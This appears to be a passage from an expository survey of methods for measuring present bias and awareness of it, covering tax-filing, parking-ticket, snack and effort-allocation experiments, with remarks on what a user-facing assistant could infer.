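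To see why the shape is enough, suppose someone can write a report today or tomorrow. Let δ = 1, and let missing the deadline lower their utility by 10 units the day after. For a person with β = 1, writing takes 2 units of effort on a quarter of days, 8 on another quarter and 12 on the other half. Tomorrow, they will write the report if the effort is below 10. Today, the expected loss from waiting is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, so they write only if the effort is 2. Their completion rate is therefore 25 percent today and, if they wait, 50 percent tomorrow.

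Now suppose someone has β = 0.7 and finds the middling days easier, at 6 units of effort instead of 8. Tomorrow the penalty will feel like 7 units, so they will write if the effort is 2 or 6. Today, waiting feels like 0.7 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.9 units, so they write only if the effort is 2. Their completion rates are also 25 and 50 percent. Sophisticated and naive people would behave the same here, because both expect to write tomorrow if the effort is 2 or 6.

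An assistant that persuaded both people to write the report on a middling day would help the present-biased person, who would spend 6 units of effort instead of an expected 7, but harm the time-consistent person, who would spend 8 instead of an expected 7.5.

The problem remains even if the analyst knows roughly how unpleasant the task is. Suppose the analyst knows the mean and variance of the payoffs but not the size of the penalty. A fully patient, time-consistent person makes the same decisions if we add the same amount to every payoff and to the penalty, or multiply them all by the same positive number. The analyst can therefore match any mean and variance with β = δ = 1. Evidence of present bias has to come from other features of the distribution, such as its skewness, which analysts rarely know anything about.

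### How the assumed distribution determines the estimate

Analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming a particular family of distributions, but Heidhues and Strack give an example in which even the right family is not enough. A person has thirty days to pay a parking fine and faces a penalty of 5 for missing the deadline. The cost of paying on a given day follows a log-normal distribution, and δ = 1. A time-consistent person with a median cost of about 2.7 behaves almost the same as a sophisticated person with β = 0.8, whose costs are more variable and have a lower median of about 1.6. Both have a completion rate of about 73 percent on the last day, and their rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

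In Heidhues and Strack's second example, the analyst assumes the wrong family of payoff distributions. The task lasts five periods, the payoffs are uniformly distributed, and the person is time-consistent. The analyst knows the exact completion rates, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that δ = 1, so only β is left to estimate. Heidhues and Strack repeat the exercise for a naive person with β = 0.9. The estimates below assume naivete, and assuming sophistication changes them by at most about 0.01.

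| Assumed distribution | Estimate when true β = 1 | Estimate when true β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The extreme value distribution, the standard choice in dynamic discrete choice models, gives the worst estimates here. An analyst could not tell from the fit that the chosen distribution was wrong. For the time-consistent person, the average log-likelihood is −1.59186 under the correct distribution and −1.59187 under the normal. An analyst who tried only the four wrong distributions and kept the best-fitting one would conclude that this person was naive with a β of 0.82.

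Lengthening the task from 30 to 60 periods helps only slightly. For the time-consistent person (β = 1), assuming the wrong family of distributions gives estimates of β between 0.76 and 0.88 with 30 periods, and between 0.79 and 0.90 with 60. For the person with β = 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number of periods grows. The estimates can also be too high. When the true distribution is logistic and β is 1, assuming extreme value payoffs gives an estimate of 1.19, which would mean that the person gives the future extra weight.

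### Asking what people would pay to be rid of the task

Heidhues and Strack propose to solve this problem by measuring, at the end of each period, how much the person would pay to be rid of the task. For a tax return, this is what they would pay to have someone else file it immediately and without hassle. If people delay because a better day may come, some days must be much better than others for doing the task, and the amount they would pay should rise steeply as they run out of chances for a better day. A present-biased person may delay an unpleasant task even if the days are much alike, so the amount they would pay changes more slowly.

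For a sophisticated person who values small sums of money equally in every period, these amounts and the completion rates together narrow β and δ to a set of possible values. The method does not rely on comparing payments on different dates, which would be a poor guide to present bias.

This method needs a lot of data. In the example with uniform payoffs and a true β of 1, five periods of answers are consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the analyst knows that δ = 1. Twenty periods determine β closely if the analyst knows δ, but otherwise cannot rule out a β of 0.84. These figures assume that the analyst knows every amount and completion rate exactly. Heidhues and Strack imagine many identical people who each answer once, but an assistant with a single user would have to spread its questions over many similar tasks.

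### Tax returns in Boston

Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, estimate β by assuming a distribution. They study 22,526 tax returns that low-income people filed at free tax-preparation sites in Boston between 2005 and 2008. Filing takes effort on the day, and the refund, averaging about $1,400, arrives two or three weeks later. Nobody in the sample owed money, so the reason to file early was to get the refund sooner. About 9 percent filed in the last seven days.

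They first fit a model without present bias to the returns from 2005 to 2007, using extreme value shocks. The estimated daily discount factor δ is 0.536, and the average filing cost is $3.34. With that δ, a $1,400 refund two weeks away is worth about 23 cents today. About 82 percent more people filed in the last seven days than the model predicts.

Martinez and colleagues then add β. They assume that people are naive, set δ at 0.99999 and the filing cost at $3, and estimate β at 0.92. The average gap between actual and predicted completion rates in the last week falls from 15.7 percentage points to 4.8. However, the model without present bias fits better by log-likelihood (−65,402 against −66,023), although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because that model takes people's expectations from actual filing rates and the naive model cannot.

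A time-consistent model can match the last week even better. With δ fixed at 0.99999 and β at 1, its predictions are off by less than one percentage point on average, but the filing cost has to be about $2,200. Martinez and colleagues reject this model because that cost is implausible and because the model mispredicts how refund sizes change over the season. Their main model assumes that the difference in convenience between filing and waiting varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of less than $2, so people have little reason to wait for a better day. They also consider larger shocks, and making them sixty times larger roughly reproduces the late rush with a δ of 0.99 and no present bias. But then people who earned about $9 an hour would file early in the last two weeks only on a day when filing was $210 more convenient than average.

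These are reasonable grounds for preferring present bias, but they are judgments about how much trouble it is to file a tax return, and the filing dates cannot confirm them. The estimate of β is also sensitive to δ. With a filing cost of $10, the estimate is 0.81 if people discount the future by about 4 percent a year and 0.99 if they discount it by less than 1 percent, though the lower discount rate fits the data much better.

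Martinez and colleagues therefore test the model on a change in incentives that they did not use to estimate it. In 2008 the US government sent many taxpayers a stimulus payment, and official publicity linked its arrival to when people filed. The payment led recipients to file 1.92 days earlier. The model with present bias predicted 2.34 days, and the model with extreme impatience instead (a δ of 0.536) predicted almost no change. This is better evidence than the fit to earlier years, but with a standard error of 0.98 days, the measured response is barely distinguishable from zero. The test also compares present bias only with extreme impatience, although a patient person who waits for a convenient day might respond to the payment too.

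A group of 1,114 filers also chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Relative to the predictions of the model without present bias, the 32 percent whose choices showed present bias filed later than the others did. This supports the idea that present bias contributes to late filing, but does not determine β.

Even if the estimate of 0.92 is right, an assistant can learn little from it about whom to help. Martinez and colleagues classify 71 percent of those who filed in the last week as potential procrastinators, meaning that they had overestimated their chance of filing earlier. But in the model, the chance they expected was 95.04 percent on average, and the true chance was 94.85 percent. An assistant that used this classification to decide whom to press would press most late filers over an average difference of about a fifth of a percentage point.

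### Forgetting

All these models assume that people remember the task every day. Ericson (2017), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, shows that this assumption biases estimates of present bias. People who may forget are much less likely to finish at the deadline, and a model that assumes perfect memory has to account for the missing completions in some other way.

*Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2016) examined 6.6 million New York City parking tickets issued to 2 million people. Their model, set out in *Online Appendices for Reminders Work, But for Whom?* (2020), includes both present bias and forgetting. A person with a $65 ticket owes an extra $10 after day 30 and another $20 after day 65. The hassle of paying varies from day to day, and they can pay only on days when they remember the ticket.

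Three versions of this model predict nearly the same payment rates over the first 70 days. In one, people have perfect memory and no present bias, and the hassle is spread evenly between zero and the equivalent of about $730, apart from a few percent of days with no hassle. In another, people are naive with β = 0.8 and the hassle goes up to about $570. In the third, people have no present bias but forget without expecting to, and the hassle goes up to about $160. Heidhues and Strack allow the hassle distribution to have any shape, but here, even with only two adjustable numbers in the distribution, payment rates barely distinguish between these explanations for delay.

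Reminder letters can reveal forgetting. A letter changes neither the fine nor the hassle of paying, so in the model it affects only people who have forgotten the ticket. If payments jump after letters arrive, and the jump moves when the city sends the letters on a different day, forgetting is the likely reason. Heffetz and colleagues used a policy change and a field experiment that varied the letters. They conclude that forgetting plays a major role in delay and that the content of the letters matters little, as one would expect if they work mainly as reminders. An assistant could run the same test by randomizing when it reminds a user, but the test would not reveal β, because present bias would still be hard to distinguish from the hassle of the task.

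Responses to the letters also varied widely between people. In *Reminders Work, but for Whom?* (2022), Heffetz and colleagues report that the people least likely to respond to tickets in general also reacted least to letters. These people paid substantial late penalties and came disproportionately from disadvantaged groups. But they reacted strongly to traditional incentives, so an assistant that found reminders useless for a user should not conclude that nothing else would work.

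Deadlines can also help people who forget. In *Deadlines and Cognitive Limitations*, Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017) varied the deadlines that a dental clinic gave patients for arranging a check-up. Patients with a fairly tight deadline acted earlier than those with no deadline, and more of them made an appointment. The researchers attribute this to limited memory and attention, so a user who does better with deadlines is not necessarily present-biased.

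Eliminating forgetfulness may make things worse for a user who is also present-biased. In the 2014 version of his paper, Ericson points out that limited memory can work as a commitment device, since a person who fears forgetting a task has a reason to do it now. Someone who expects a reminder can safely put it off. Present-biased people may therefore do better with unexpected reminders, which an assistant cannot provide if it always sends reminders on time.

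## Experiments that compare plans with later choices

The date someone finishes a task doesn't show what they had planned to do. An experimenter can also record the plan by asking people to choose in advance, then again from the same options when the time comes. Economists call this a revision design. In most versions, participants know that either answer may take effect, so they have a reason to answer honestly both times.

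### Snacks and Greek letters

In the classic experiment, from 1998, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, then unexpectedly let them change their minds a week later. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reports that, on average, about 50 percent chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 percent did so on the day. Far more people switched to an unhealthy snack than away from one.

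Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, used a revision design to estimate β. They recruited 102 Berkeley students for seven weeks of tedious work. The tasks were transcribing a line of blurry Greek letters and completing four rows of Tetris, each of which took a little under a minute. In week 1 the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. Depending on the rate, each task done in week 2 reduced the work in week 3 by between half a task and one and a half tasks. In week 2, with the work about to start, the students made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then randomly picked one of each student's choices from either week, and the student had to carry it out. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, however they had divided the work.

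The main analysis covers 80 students. In advance, they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks out of a possible 50 to week 2. On the day they assigned 24.1, about 9 percent fewer. To turn this change into an estimate of β, Augenblick and colleagues assume that doing e tasks costs e^γ units of utility, where a γ above 1 makes each additional task more unpleasant than the one before. Suppose the exchange rate is one for one and δ = 1. On the day, a student who does a share x of the work in the first week has balanced the two weeks' costs when

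$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{\gamma-1} = \beta$$

When the student chooses in advance, β drops out, as it did for the evening sign-ups at the gym, so the right-hand side is 1 and the student plans an equal split. Augenblick and colleagues estimate γ from how students respond to the exchange rates, and then β from how their choices differ from their plans. They find a γ of 1.59 and a β of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03 for β.

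Most of the same students also divided $20 between payment dates three or six weeks apart and took any immediate payment home in cash. The estimated β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis used only the three-week delays. Students' β for effort and β for money were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

### Why choices about money can mislead

The model predicts some difference of this kind, because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. A person who can borrow and save freely should take the later payment whenever its return exceeds the market interest rate, however present-biased they are.

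Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, illustrate this with two people who each earn 3 units a week for two weeks and can borrow or save at no interest. Their utility from spending c in a week is ln(c), so an extra unit is worth about 1/c to them. The first person values both weeks equally and spends 3 units in each. The second gives next week half the weight, so they borrow to spend 4 units this week and 2 the next. A little extra money is then worth 1/3 per unit to the first person in either week. To the second, it is worth 1/4 this week and 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4 next week. Both will therefore wait a week for a slightly larger payment, so an experimenter who offered them dated payments would see no difference in patience, even though they spend their money differently.

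If people can borrow only a little, or only at rising rates, their choices between money now and money later depend on how short of cash they are. Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. Each week for three weeks, households chose between various amounts immediately and 300 francs (about 60 US cents) a week later. On average, they wanted more than four francs next week in exchange for one franc today. They wanted even more in weeks when they had suffered a theft, an illness or damage to their property, and less in weeks when they had more income or savings. An assistant that sees a user take a small payment early may therefore learn only that the user is short of cash after an unexpected expense.

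The households were about equally impatient whether the earlier payment was due immediately or in a week. Dean and Sautmann show that present-biased households can behave this way when borrowing is limited, so the pattern isn't enough to conclude that β is 1.

Some people treat experimental payments as separate from their wider finances. In *How Soon Is Now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017) had 494 people in Nairobi divide money between earlier and later dates, and sent the payments to their phones. Some participants received same-day payments as they left the session, and others at the end of the business day. With immediate payment, the estimates of β ranged from 0.90 to 0.92. With end-of-day payment, participants placed less than 1 percent extra value on same-day money. Their time preferences were not significantly related to measures of how short of cash they were. Someone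 simply comparing interest rates would have taken full advantage of returns above 100 percent over four weeks, but most participants with substantial savings did not.

The Berkeley students, who also received immediate cash, shifted about as much money as the participants in Nairobi did, even though their estimated bias was so small. They assigned 54 cents more of their $20 to the earlier date when it was immediate, or 2.7 percent of the total, compared with a shift of 2.8 percentage points in Nairobi. The estimates of β may differ because the Berkeley students usually put all their money on one date. Under the model, this implies that they were nearly indifferent about when the money arrived, so even a β very close to 1 could produce a large shift.

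Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method of dividing a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but results varied widely between studies, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. Imai and colleagues also found that researchers had modestly over-reported present bias, and correcting for this narrowed the gap between money and other rewards. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, reports that their average β for effort was 0.89, or between 0.90 and 0.99 after the correction, and that they found no present bias for money. The Berkeley estimate for effort is therefore typical, but the true average may be closer to 1.

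Mistakes on difficult questions can also look like impatience. In Mali, between 10 and 15 percent of the choice lists contained contradictory answers, and illiterate participants gave such answers almost twice as often as literate ones. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found that people make errors resembling present bias even when they value immediate payments that shrink by a fixed percentage in several steps, a calculation like discounting but with no waiting. This problem mostly affects experiments that compare short and long delays in one sitting. A revision design asks the same question twice, so a mistake made both times does not look like a change of plan.

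### What a change of plan can prove

Nobody can borrow or save transcription tasks, so the effort study avoids the main problem with money, but taste shocks can still affect its results. A student may plan to do half the work next Tuesday and then have an unusually busy Tuesday. Strack and Taubinsky show that such surprises can produce a general drift toward the easier or more tempting option even when everyone is time-consistent. They reproduce the snack results with a population of only time-consistent people. Researchers have often assumed that the surprises cancel out, so that the drift must come from time inconsistency.

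On the day, each person in this population has a 20 percent chance of feeling overfull and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise they prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so they choose it. Suppose 38 percent of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62 percent do. In advance, the share choosing the healthy snack is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent. On the day it is 20 percent. About 30 percent of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

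The example works because a choice shows which snack someone prefers but not how strongly. People who plan ahead consider how strong their later preferences might be, whereas a researcher who counts choices weights them all equally. The argument doesn't depend on the example's perhaps odd assumption that so many people know a week ahead how full they will be.

The general result, which Strack and Taubinsky published in its final form in 2026, concerns options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do in the first week. Preferences over these options are single-peaked if one option is best and the others get worse the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose an analyst knows a person's complete ranking in advance and the exact probability of every ranking they might have on the day, all of them single-peaked and without ties. The person could be time-consistent if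 the analyst can find utilities u_ω(x), one for each option x in each state ω, that match the rankings on the day and whose average

$$\sum_{\omega} f_\omega\, u_\omega(x)$$

matches the ranking in advance. Here f_ω is the probability of state ω, which might be "busy" or "overfull".

Strack and Taubinsky prove that a person's choices contradict time consistency only if the person prefers some option a to another option b in advance and then prefers b to a in every possible state on the day.

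An example with two options shows why. Suppose someone plans to eat the healthy snack but prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit of utility on 99 percent of days. If they prefer the healthy one by 100 units on the remaining 1 percent, the plan has an expected advantage of 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 units, so it is sensible. An analyst who sees only choices cannot rule out a preference that strong on the rare days. With more options, the same argument requires adjusting the utility of one option without changing the order of the others, and single-peaked preferences guarantee that this is possible.

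The requirement of certainty makes the test very weak. If a user always plans to do half of a job on Monday but does less than half 49 times out of 50, the record is still compatible with time consistency. Assuming that extra work becomes steadily more unpleasant hardly strengthens the test. More complicated contradictions can arise with options that have no natural order, such as several kinds of food. They cannot arise if every option has some chance of being the person's favorite on the day, which standard statistical models of such choices assume. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment whose data contain a reversal that happens with certainty.

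Repeated measurements give no support to the idea that plan revisions mainly reflect a fixed personal β. If they did, and surprises were too small to matter in practice, a person who revises a plan more than others do should do so again on another occasion. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger that measured the same people's revisions twice. The correlation was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation. In the Berkeley effort data, they explain at most 2 percent. Surprises would lower these figures, but so would careless answers.

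Other evidence favors present bias. Strack and Taubinsky acknowledge that people in most studies revise toward immediate gratification, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In week 4 of the effort study, Augenblick and colleagues let students decide whether their advance choices or their later choices would be much more likely to count. When the decision was free, 47 of the 80 students favored their advance choices. These students had earlier cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks when the day came, and the others by 0.9. Busy Tuesdays alone would not explain why the students who had revised more wanted to make revision harder. But hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for the commitment, and Strack and Taubinsky show that adding such data still does not determine β.

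### One set of choices, many values of β

The theorem concerns whether β could be 1. Strack and Taubinsky also ask how much an estimate of β can vary given the same data. They imagine an effort experiment with results much like those from Berkeley. A person plans to do half the work in the first week, but then does 45 percent of the work that week on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The analyst knows γ and sets δ to 1.

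Let θ₁ and θ₂ measure how unpleasant the work is in the first and second weeks. On the day, the share x that the person chooses satisfies

$$(\gamma-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{E[\theta_2]}{E[\theta_1]} + \ln\beta$$

where the expectations depend on what the person knows by then. The usual analysis assumes that the term with θ₁ and θ₂ averages zero, so that news about the two weeks cancels out. In that case β is (45/55)^(γ−1), which is 0.82 if γ = 2 and 0.67 if γ = 3.

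However, the news may concern one week more than the other. Suppose the person already knows how hard the first week will be but not the second. Because there is a small chance that the second week will be terrible, they plan extra work in the first week as a precaution. Usually they then learn that the second week will be fine and move some work into it, which looks like present bias but is a response to the news. If γ = 2, the analyst has to multiply the usual estimate of 0.82 by about 1.13 to correct for this, which gives 0.93.

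If the uncertainty is about the first week, the same precaution leads the person to plan less work for that week. Most of the time the first week turns out fine, and a time-consistent person would then do more than they had planned. This person does less than planned, so their present bias must be stronger than it appears. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies 0.82 by about 0.88, which gives 0.72.

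The table shows the estimates of β under these and other assumptions, all of which fit the data exactly.

| What the person learns between plan and choice | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both weeks are, with independent costs from the same distribution | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard the second week is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first week is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard both weeks are, where the second equals the first times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
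| How hard the first week is, where surprises grow by half by the second | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first week is, where surprises shrink by half by the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In the last two rows, surprises grow or shrink on a logarithmic scale. They might grow in a project that gets harder the longer it runs, and shrink as a cold clears up.

The extreme values of 0.15 and 8.17 are not very believable. They require the unpleasantness of the work to vary so much that a first week one standard deviation worse than the median is more than seven times as bad as the median. They also assume a γ of 3, whereas the Berkeley estimate was about 1.6. With that value, the assumptions in the table give estimates between about 0.78 and 1.1. This is still a wide range, because an assistant that used 0.78 would treat the user as clearly present-biased, while one that used 1.1 would conclude that they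 gave the future too much weight.

Strack and Taubinsky reach a similar conclusion from the actual Berkeley data. They allow surprises to make either week's work more or less unpleasant by any factor, and they drop the most extreme 20 percent of individual estimates. The remaining data are consistent with any β from 0.66 to 1.12. The published standard error of 0.03 covers only the uncertainty that comes from having just 80 students.

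### Pricing the options

Strack and Taubinsky show that an experimenter can fix the design by measuring how strong each preference is. In the snack experiment, the experimenter would ask people, once in advance and once on the day, how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. Both times, the money would be due on the same date, well after the snack.

Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80 percent chance that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20 percent chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. On average, they then value getting the healthy snack at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. A time-consistent person's advance price must equal the average of their later prices, because in advance they consider the same possibilities with the same weights. This person's advance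 price is $1 and their later average is $0.20, so they are not time-consistent. Their choices between the snacks alone could not have shown this, since the overfull eaters in the earlier example make the same choices.

With work instead of snacks, an analyst can calculate β directly from the wages people ask for. Suppose a job's expected disutility, measured in dollars, is c, and the worker receives a wage w long after doing it. In advance, β again drops out, so the lowest wage the worker will accept is c. On the day, β multiplies only the wage, so the worker asks for c/β on average. If a worker asks for $10 a week ahead but an average of $12.50 on the day, their β is 10/12.50, or 0.8. A busy day raises the wage they ask for and a quiet day lowers it, but these surprises average out because the analyst is now averaging amounts instead of counting choices. Augenblick and Rabin priced unpleasant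 work in this way.

Money performed badly as a reward in the earlier experiments because they asked people to compare money on one date with money on another, so the answers depended on whether people could borrow or save in between. Here, the money is due on a single date and serves only as a unit of measurement. The value of this unit must not change between the two questions. Small sums are best because an extra dollar is then worth about the same as the one before, and the payment should be far enough away that nothing the person learns between the questions changes what it is worth to them. The method would not work for a user who lost their job between the two questions and expected to be short of cash when the payment came.

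Strack and Taubinsky suggest a design that uses work instead of money as the unit, in which people divide work between next week and a date a year away. Whether next Tuesday is busy is unrelated to how unpleasant the work will be a year later, so the distant work can measure how unpleasant the near work is. This would use the same kind of task as the Berkeley study, with only the date changed.

Pricing cannot separate present bias from overoptimism. Someone who always underestimates how tired they will be on the day will ask for too little in advance, even if they have no present bias (β = 1). Strack and Taubinsky define a time-consistent person as one who also predicts correctly, so their test would reject time consistency in this case. The method also does not distinguish present bias from a dislike of resisting temptation.

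An assistant could use this method by asking a user on several evenings how much credit, payable next year, would persuade them to do their accounts the next day, and then asking again when that day comes. It would have to ask often enough to average out surprises. It would also have to act on some of the answers, or the user would have little reason to answer carefully.

### Why one β may not be enough

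Even an experiment that measures revisions perfectly may not find a number that stays the same over time for each person. The β-δ model assumes a person applies the same rule every week, so they will be as impatient about an immediate reward next month as they are today. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) calls this time invariance and tests it with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. Each student first chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and then between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five. Four weeks later, they faced the second set of choices again, with the $100 now available immediately.

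A person with β below 1 should be equally impatient in the first and third sets of choices and more patient in the second. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 61 changed their choices between the second and third sets and so were time-inconsistent, but only 3 of them followed the predicted pattern. Another 25 of the 61 were no more impatient about immediate money than about later money in the first session, so someone who saw only that session would have concluded that they were time-consistent. Of the 61, 37 became more impatient and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

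The rewards were money, and Halevy suspects that many of the students were short of cash. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment in at least one of the two sets that offered them, and only 4 of these were equally impatient both times. Even without these 25, 41 of the remaining 92 students were time-inconsistent. An assistant that estimated a user's β in March should therefore check it again before relying on it in June.

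Halevy also criticizes the Berkeley effort study because the students made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, and because each advance choice was much less likely to take effect than the corresponding later choice. Augenblick and colleagues made the probabilities equal in a replication, but Halevy notes that the students' later choices then differed significantly from their plans only at high exchange rates.

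Reddinger tested whether the probability that a choice takes effect changes the estimate of β. He hired online workers to count zeros in strings of digits and let them divide 360 strings between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. One group knew that each of their choices had a 10 percent chance of taking effect, as is usual in such experiments. Their estimated β was 0.90, almost the same as in Berkeley. Another group made their Wednesday choice knowing that it would take effect, and their estimated β was 0.28.

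Workers were assigned to groups at random, so both groups should have had similar weeks, and surprises are less likely to explain this difference than they are to explain an ordinary change of plan. However, the estimate of 0.28 is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19. A low β also may not require certainty that a choice will take effect, since workers whose choice had a 50 percent chance of taking effect had a β of 0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.28. Still, the result suggests that the usual estimates of about 0.9 could be too high for everyday life, where someone who decides to skip the gym does skip it.

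Another experiment found the opposite of present bias for unpleasant work. Students in Canada transcribed Greek letters, as in the Berkeley experiment, but had to do the whole job on one day instead of dividing it between two. Given a choice between two days, they did it immediately 78 percent of the time. They chose the earlier day about half the time even when waiting would have meant less work. To fit these choices, the β-δ model needs a β of about 1.5, which would mean that the students cared more about future effort than present effort. A more natural explanation is that people like to get a job over with, a preference the model has no term for. A user might therefore hurry to finish a job that an assistant offers all at once, but put off the same job if it is offered in small pieces.

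## Measuring whether people foresee their own present bias

A revision design records what people want to do later and what they then do, but not what they expected to do. In the Berkeley experiment, students knew that an advance choice might bind them, so a naive student and a sophisticated one with the same β would have planned the same amount of work. They would also have made the same choice on the day. Researchers therefore need other data to estimate β̂.

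In the gym example, with a benefit of 8 units and β = 0.7, the person wants to go whenever the effort is below 8 but actually goes only when it is below 5.6. They expect to go when it is below 8β̂, which is 8 for a naive person, 6.4 for someone with β̂ = 0.8 and 5.6 for a sophisticated person. Researchers often report the share of the bias that a person foresees, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), which is two thirds for the person with β̂ = 0.8.

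### Comparing predictions with behavior

The simplest method is to ask people what they will do and compare their answers with what they do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They also predicted how much immediate work they would choose on those later dates. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the errors in these predictions that participants understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, this means a β̂ of at least 0.96.

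Participants also wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked just after finishing some than when asked before starting. Augenblick and Rabin call this projection bias, because people project their current tiredness onto the future. If an assistant asked about tomorrow's workout right after today's, the user would plan less than usual. They would then seem better than usual at sticking to their plans, and the assistant would underestimate their present bias.

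People predict other people's present bias better than their own. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2025) asked participants in a similar experiment to predict both their own choices and those of other participants. Participants' estimated β was 0.82, but their predictions implied a β of 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves. They therefore foresaw about 70 percent of other people's present bias and none of their own.

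In the 2016 version of the paper, Fedyk also describes a survey of 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco. The students had to email their instructor their choice of a company to analyze by April 2. No two students could have the same company, so they had a reason to be early. In January they predicted, on average, that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. The survey shows that the students knew enough to make a good forecast but did not apply it to themselves, although the dates do not show that they were present-biased, for the reasons that Heidhues and Strack give.

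Naivete about present bias is only one possible reason for such errors. In the published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, participants who were more naive about themselves than about others also tended to be more optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much free time they would have. Someone who fully understands their present bias but underestimates the effort of going to the gym will also predict too many visits. An analyst who attributes the whole error to β̂ will wrongly call this person naive. An assistant that explained present bias to them would be repeating what they already knew.

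Rewarding accurate predictions creates another difficulty, because people can make their predictions come true. Suppose the gym-goer with β = 0.7 predicts a visit that takes 6 units of effort, and a correct prediction earns them 0.6 units of utility later. Without the reward, the visit is worth −0.4 to them on the day. The reward adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so they go. A sophisticated person might foresee this and predict a visit to commit themselves to going. In the 2016 version, Fedyk kept the rewards between 10 and 40 cents and gave half of the participants no reward. The results did not depend on the reward.

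### Separating effort from money

In both of these experiments, participants received their wages after all the work, so nobody chose between work and immediate money. To calculate β̂, the researchers had to assume that people have the same β and the same β̂ for money as for effort. This assumption is doubtful, since most studies find much less present bias for money than for effort.

An online experiment in 2021 and 2022 avoided the assumption by lasting three days and paying everyone on the third. Let β_e and β_m stand for present bias over effort and over money, and let δ = 1. The weight that a person gives to the wage, relative to the work, then depends on when each is due:

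| Work | Payment | Relative weight on the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Later | β_m |
| Later | Later | β_m/β_e |
| Now | Now | 1 |

Dividing the first weight by the second gives β_e, and dividing the first by the third gives β_m. Nobody in the older experiments was in the third situation. A prediction about immediate work with later pay depends on β̂_m, not β̂_e, so those experiments could measure people's awareness of their present bias over effort only by assuming that β̂_e and β̂_m were equal. The new experiment also asked people on the first day to predict how much work they would choose, on the second day, to do on the third. Comparing this prediction with their prediction for immediate work gives β̂_e.

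Participants chose between 3 and 13 jobs at each of five wages, and each additional job took longer than the one before. The main analysis covers 80 people. They chose about 4.2 more tasks, or 14 percent more, when the work was for a later day, and they predicted a difference of 3.1. For effort, the estimates range from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂, depending on the version of the model, so these people foresaw roughly 60 percent of their present bias. For money, the estimates of β range from 0.93 to 1.09 and are not significantly different from 1.

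When the experimenters analyzed the same data under the old assumption, they got a β of 0.71 and a β̂ of 0.74, as if people had foreseen 90 percent of their bias. The assumption also pushed the estimate of δ above 1, which would mean that people cared more about later days than earlier ones. Treating effort and money alike makes people in these data look more sophisticated than they are, so it does not explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little sophistication. A more likely reason is that participants in the new experiment only had to predict what they would choose the next day, whereas sessions in the older experiments were a week apart.

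The estimates of β̂ are imprecise. When the model allows effort and money to differ, β̂ for effort is not significantly different from either β or 1. The simpler comparison of task numbers does rule out complete naivete, since the predicted difference of 3.1 tasks has a standard error of 1.3. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people foresee some of their present bias, but weak evidence about how much.

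The result for money has a different weakness. Participants received "immediate" payments in the evening, after they had finished the day's work, and the experiment may have missed present bias over money because of this delay. In Nairobi, Balakrishnan and colleagues detected such bias only when they paid people at once.

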